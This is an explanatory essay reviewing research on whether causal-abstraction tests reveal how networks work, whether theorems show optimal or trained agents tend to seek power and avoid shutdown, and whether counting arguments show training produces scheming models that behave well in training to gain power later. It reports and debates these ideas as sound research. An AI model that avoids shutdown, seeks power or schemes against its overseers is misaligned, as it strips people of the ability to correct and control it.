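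The variable is rarely stored in a few separate neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates. They usually require this map to be linear and train it to make the tests succeed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without the linearity requirement, for any algorithm that solves the task, some alignment map matches the network to it perfectly.

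The theorem has five assumptions:

- there are at most countably many inputs, as there are for text;
- every layer is injective;
- at every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that produces it;
- each layer has enough neurons for the algorithm's variables and at least one to spare;
- the network solves the task.

Countably many inputs give only countably many hidden states, while a real coordinate can take uncountably many values. The proof can therefore choose an alignment map under which no two inputs share a value in any new coordinate. Each new coordinate then identifies the input, so one can compute any variable of any algorithm from it. This requires the map from inputs to hidden states to be injective, because two inputs with the same hidden state would get the same coordinate values.

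Copying a coordinate from one run into another produces a combination that no ordinary input gives. The alignment map can be defined to send this combination back to any unused hidden state, including one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Surjectivity guarantees that such a state exists. In effect, the alignment map stores the right answer for every possible test. The network needs little more than distinct states for distinct inputs and a way to produce each answer.

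Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights are almost surely injective when the states at all positions are taken together. Their construction requires exact arithmetic, because a 16-bit coordinate has at most 65,536 values and so can't give each of a million sentences a different label. However, their experiments found much the same problem on ordinary computers.

The experiments on sentences about giving used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. A flexible nonlinear map matched models of every size to the algorithm almost perfectly, even when they were randomly initialized. The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, including before the first step.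 Linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A random model doesn't, so the trained map must be supplying the solution. In a second task, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the network matched two of the candidate algorithms much less well in the third layer, which might indicate where it does the comparison. With nonlinear maps, that difference between layers disappeared. Random networks reached a match of over 80%. One algorithm, which copies the first vector before computing the answer, stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were too small, so the theorem's "any algorithm" still means only that a suitable map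 exists, which may be larger than the ones tested.

Defenders of causal abstraction can object that a table of answers is an extreme form of overfitting, which testing on new data would expose. There is good evidence for this, since the learned map failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. But when the names were familiar and only the sentences were new, the map succeeded even on random models. An ordinary test set is therefore not enough, because the new data have to differ from the training data in a way that a table can't handle.

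Another defence is to allow only linear maps, to which the theorem doesn't apply. But nobody has shown that networks store everything linearly, and there is evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. A linear map could then miss an algorithm that the network uses. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they may learn part of the task too. The dispute is about Premise 4, whether the match tells us how the network works, since the match exists either way. Anyone who wants to certify a model this way should at least check that the same kind of map fails on a random network.

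### Reward functions that favour power

Many people worry that advanced AI systems will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online companion to a book on the subject, compares them to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) made part of this idea precise.

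"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" considers an agent that moves between finitely many states of an environment. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal agent collects as much reward as possible. The paper defines a state's power as the reward an optimal agent could obtain from that state, averaged over many reward functions. When the environment has certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and, for a very patient agent, to avoid being shut down.

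"Most" refers to a count of reward permutations. For example, suppose a patient agent can shut down for good or stay on and settle in state A or state B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown, A and B in six orders. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so staying on is optimal in the other four. The general proof pairs each order in which shutdown is best with one in which staying on is best, by swapping the rewards of shutdown and A. Different orders give different swapped orders, so shutdown is best in at most half of them.

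The count covers every reward function, because it holds for all permutations of each one. It also implies a probability for any distribution that treats the states symmetrically, such as independent random rewards. Turner and Tadepalli strengthened the bound in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In a toy environment with three ways to stay on, at least three-quarters of the permutations make it optimal to avoid shutdown. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

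The theorem does not show that designers are equally likely to write down every permutation of a reward function. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. If designers nearly always rewarded obedient shutdown, their agents would nearly always shut down, and the theorem would still be true. But Turner and colleagues caution that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

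The count also depends on how we describe the environment. Suppose we record what the agent's screen shows at shutdown, and the agent can choose among eight displays. There are now eight shutdown states and two others, so shutdown is optimal in 80% of the permutations, even though the machine is the same. Staying on usually does lead to far more different futures than shutting down, but that is a judgement about which differences a goal is likely to be about, and we have to make it before we count.

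The power-seeking theorems also assume optimal agents, which trained agents may not be. Turner later argued that trained agents don't generally optimize their reward, because training reinforces behaviour that led to reward without necessarily making reward the goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this caution applies to the power-seeking theorems, and leaves open the empirical question of whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable. Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper drops the assumption of optimality and requires only that a decision-maker be retargetable, meaning that permuting its parameters can redirect its choices from one set of options to another. Whether trained networks are retargetable in this way, with every permutation counting equally, again depends on training.

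Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to bring training into the theorem. They assume that the agent learns a reward function drawn uniformly at random from all those under which its behaviour in training was optimal. The agent then enters a new situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Since the training data don't restrict the rewards of the new states, permuting those rewards gives another function that fits the data. If the agent is patient enough and can reach n states that it can keep revisiting, it avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the functions, which is 99% when n is 99.

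They list these assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them. One important assumption is that no reward is negative. The agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can stay in some other states and collect their rewards repeatedly. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying in such a state forever is worth about 100 times its reward for one step. If every state instead carries a penalty, as when developers penalize an agent for each step so that it finishes quickly, shutting down is usually optimal because it ends the penalties.

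The uniform draw is the more serious problem, because networks don't learn a separate reward for each state. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end learned to run right even when the coin was elsewhere. That was the wrong goal, but it was a simple rule that carried over to new levels, whereas a uniform draw would have given the new states unrelated rewards. Krakovna and Kramar therefore show what follows if training doesn't constrain the rewards in new states at all, and the CoinRun example suggests that training does constrain them.

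In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are drawn at random. Gallow represents desires as a function that assigns a number to each way the world could be. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second, so counting desires can't show which action they tend to favour. Gallow therefore places a probability distribution over desires and asks whether an action has a better than 1/n chance of being the rational choice among n actions.

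Gallow finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance, another towards preserving one's present desires, and a third towards actions that allow more choices later. There is no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. The biases can conflict, because an action that allows more choices often makes the future less predictable. In an online discussion, Gallow could not say which effect would be stronger in a particular case. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

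One reply is that comparing actions in pairs hides the effect. If 90 of 100 possible plans begin with acquiring technology, and random desires are equally likely to favour any of the 100, then in any pair of plans each is equally likely to be preferred, but the best of all 100 begins with acquiring technology 90% of the time. Gallow's third bias captures part of this. The size of the effect depends on the decision the agent faces and on the distribution over desires, and Gallow named that distribution as the natural place to object.

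Even an agent that benefits from power may not pursue it to a dangerous degree. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would seek it, and that they would seek enough of it to disempower humanity. Money would help most people, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Thorstad argues that neither the theorems nor the leading informal arguments establish the third claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) agrees that theorems with strong assumptions give limited support, but argues that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Unlike a bank robber, an agent with that much power might not have to give up much else it cares about.

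### Counting possible schemers

An AI system is scheming if it performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses an argument that training is likely to produce schemers. According to this argument, a model that simply wants to do its task needs fairly specific goals, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all of them give it a reason to behave well now and wait. "More" schemers therefore get high reward, so other things equal, we should expect training to select one.

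Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have reason to think training avoids it. The report's overall estimate is about a 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level, understands its situation and was trained with standard methods.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They use the same reasoning to reach the plainly false conclusion that neural networks should memorize their training data and fail on everything else. There are more ways to overfit than to generalize, because a network that overfits can do anything on new inputs, while generalizing requires a fairly specific function.

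Their example is adding two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,100,828 functions assign an answer to each question. After training on 992 questions, about 10^430,096,561 functions still fit the training data perfectly. The share of these that get more than half of the other questions right is about 10^−185,000,000. Networks do learn to add, but they would almost certainly fail to if training drew uniformly from the functions that fit.

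Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on other data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do this. These networks were nearly perfect on the training set but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training from the same setup reached 98.5%, even though some of the bad networks were nearby in weight space.

#### Functions, weights and outcomes

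Several commenters replied that the essay counts the wrong things, because simple functions correspond to many more settings of the weights than complicated ones, so counting weight settings doesn't predict overfitting. The experiment by Mingard and colleagues supports this objection. If every labelling of their test images were equally likely, a typical one would get half the images wrong, but random networks that fit the training data got fewer than 2% wrong on average.

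So the parody refutes arguments that count functions, but not those that count weights. Counting weights doesn't establish the original argument's conclusion either, because nobody has measured what share of well-performing weights produces schemers. Defenders instead argue from simplicity. One commenter points out that a long list of possible goals and a short description are two ways of looking at the same thing, because any goal can fill the gap when a description leaves the goal open.

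Suppose each extra bit in a model's description halves its probability. Let an honest model need 100 bits for its ability to plan and 50 for the intended goal. Let a schemer need the same 100 bits, another 20 for pretending to have the intended goal, and b bits for its actual goal, which can be anything. There are 2^b such goals, but the b bits needed to describe each one make it 2^b times less likely, so the two factors cancel. Schemers as a group are then 2^30 times as likely as honest models, however many possible goals there are. If pretending took 80 bits instead of 20, honest models would be 2^30 times as likely as schemers.

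The argument now depends on whether the strategy of scheming is simpler than the intended goal, by whatever measure of simplicity training follows, and no longer on the number of goals, which had seemed central. Another commenter therefore asked what counting goals still adds to the argument. Defenders answer that some weighting is always necessary, and that under every reasonable one they can think of, most of the weight goes to goals that people wouldn't want.

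Belrose and Pope expect training's bias towards simplicity to work against scheming. Scheming seems to require long chains of reasoning, which they think are hard for networks to implement, and a sudden change of behaviour in response to subtle cues, whereas networks tend to learn functions that change gradually. They also doubt that a network has a separate slot for a goal. On their view, a goal is a way of describing patterns of behaviour, so if training produces the right behaviour in all the situations a system is likely to meet, there is no separate goal that could still be wrong. Defenders reply that the argument is about powerful AI systems, which would already be able to plan and deceive, so training would already have developed most of the abilities that scheming requires.

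Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising on its own is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody removes a reason to expect scheming, but it doesn't support a number that low. The rest of their case depends on their claims about simplicity, which they present only briefly.

The distribution over training outcomes ultimately matters, and it differs from both counts. In the experiments by Pakman and colleagues, trained networks still did better on new images than random networks that fit the same data. Critics of the counting argument can therefore appeal directly to what training produces. In CoinRun, for example, placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to make the agent go for the coin rather than pursue any of the enormous number of strange goals that would also have fitted those levels.

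This is good evidence about agents that are too simple to scheme, but weaker evidence about systems that could. A capable schemer with any goal would give the right answers in training and in anything it recognized as a test, so both sides predict good results on such tests. Some defenders add that overfitting was a serious practical problem until researchers found methods that avoid it, and that nobody yet knows whether those methods also avoid scheming.

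#### Which space to count in

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, an essay from May 2026, traces the disagreement to an old puzzle about how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random in the disk. Each method treats its possibilities equally, so "random" has no definite meaning until somebody says how the chord is drawn. The essay argues that a "random" goal likewise has no definite meaning until somebody says how the goal is chosen.

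One commenter objected that the choice of space hardly matters, because friendly goals are a tiny fraction of almost any space. The essay's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. The commenter then proposed a specific space, all possible settings of an enormous transformer's floating-point weights, and argued that some of these networks would be superintelligent, but surely very few of those would be friendly.

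That space is at least finite and well defined, but treating its members equally is a strange choice. So many floating-point numbers are enormous that nearly every network in the space would have weights that no training run would produce. The author accepted this starting point as more reasonable and answered with an analogy. Of the possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs. Yet evolution has produced many clever animals with legs, because selection favoured them.

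Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author grants that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it should count for less the further the space being counted is from how developers actually train these systems. The commenter largely agrees that the details of training matter most, but starts from the view that friendliness is extremely unlikely unless training overcomes those odds. The author thinks we don't know how hard it is to set up a selection process that reliably produces AI systems that don't kill us.
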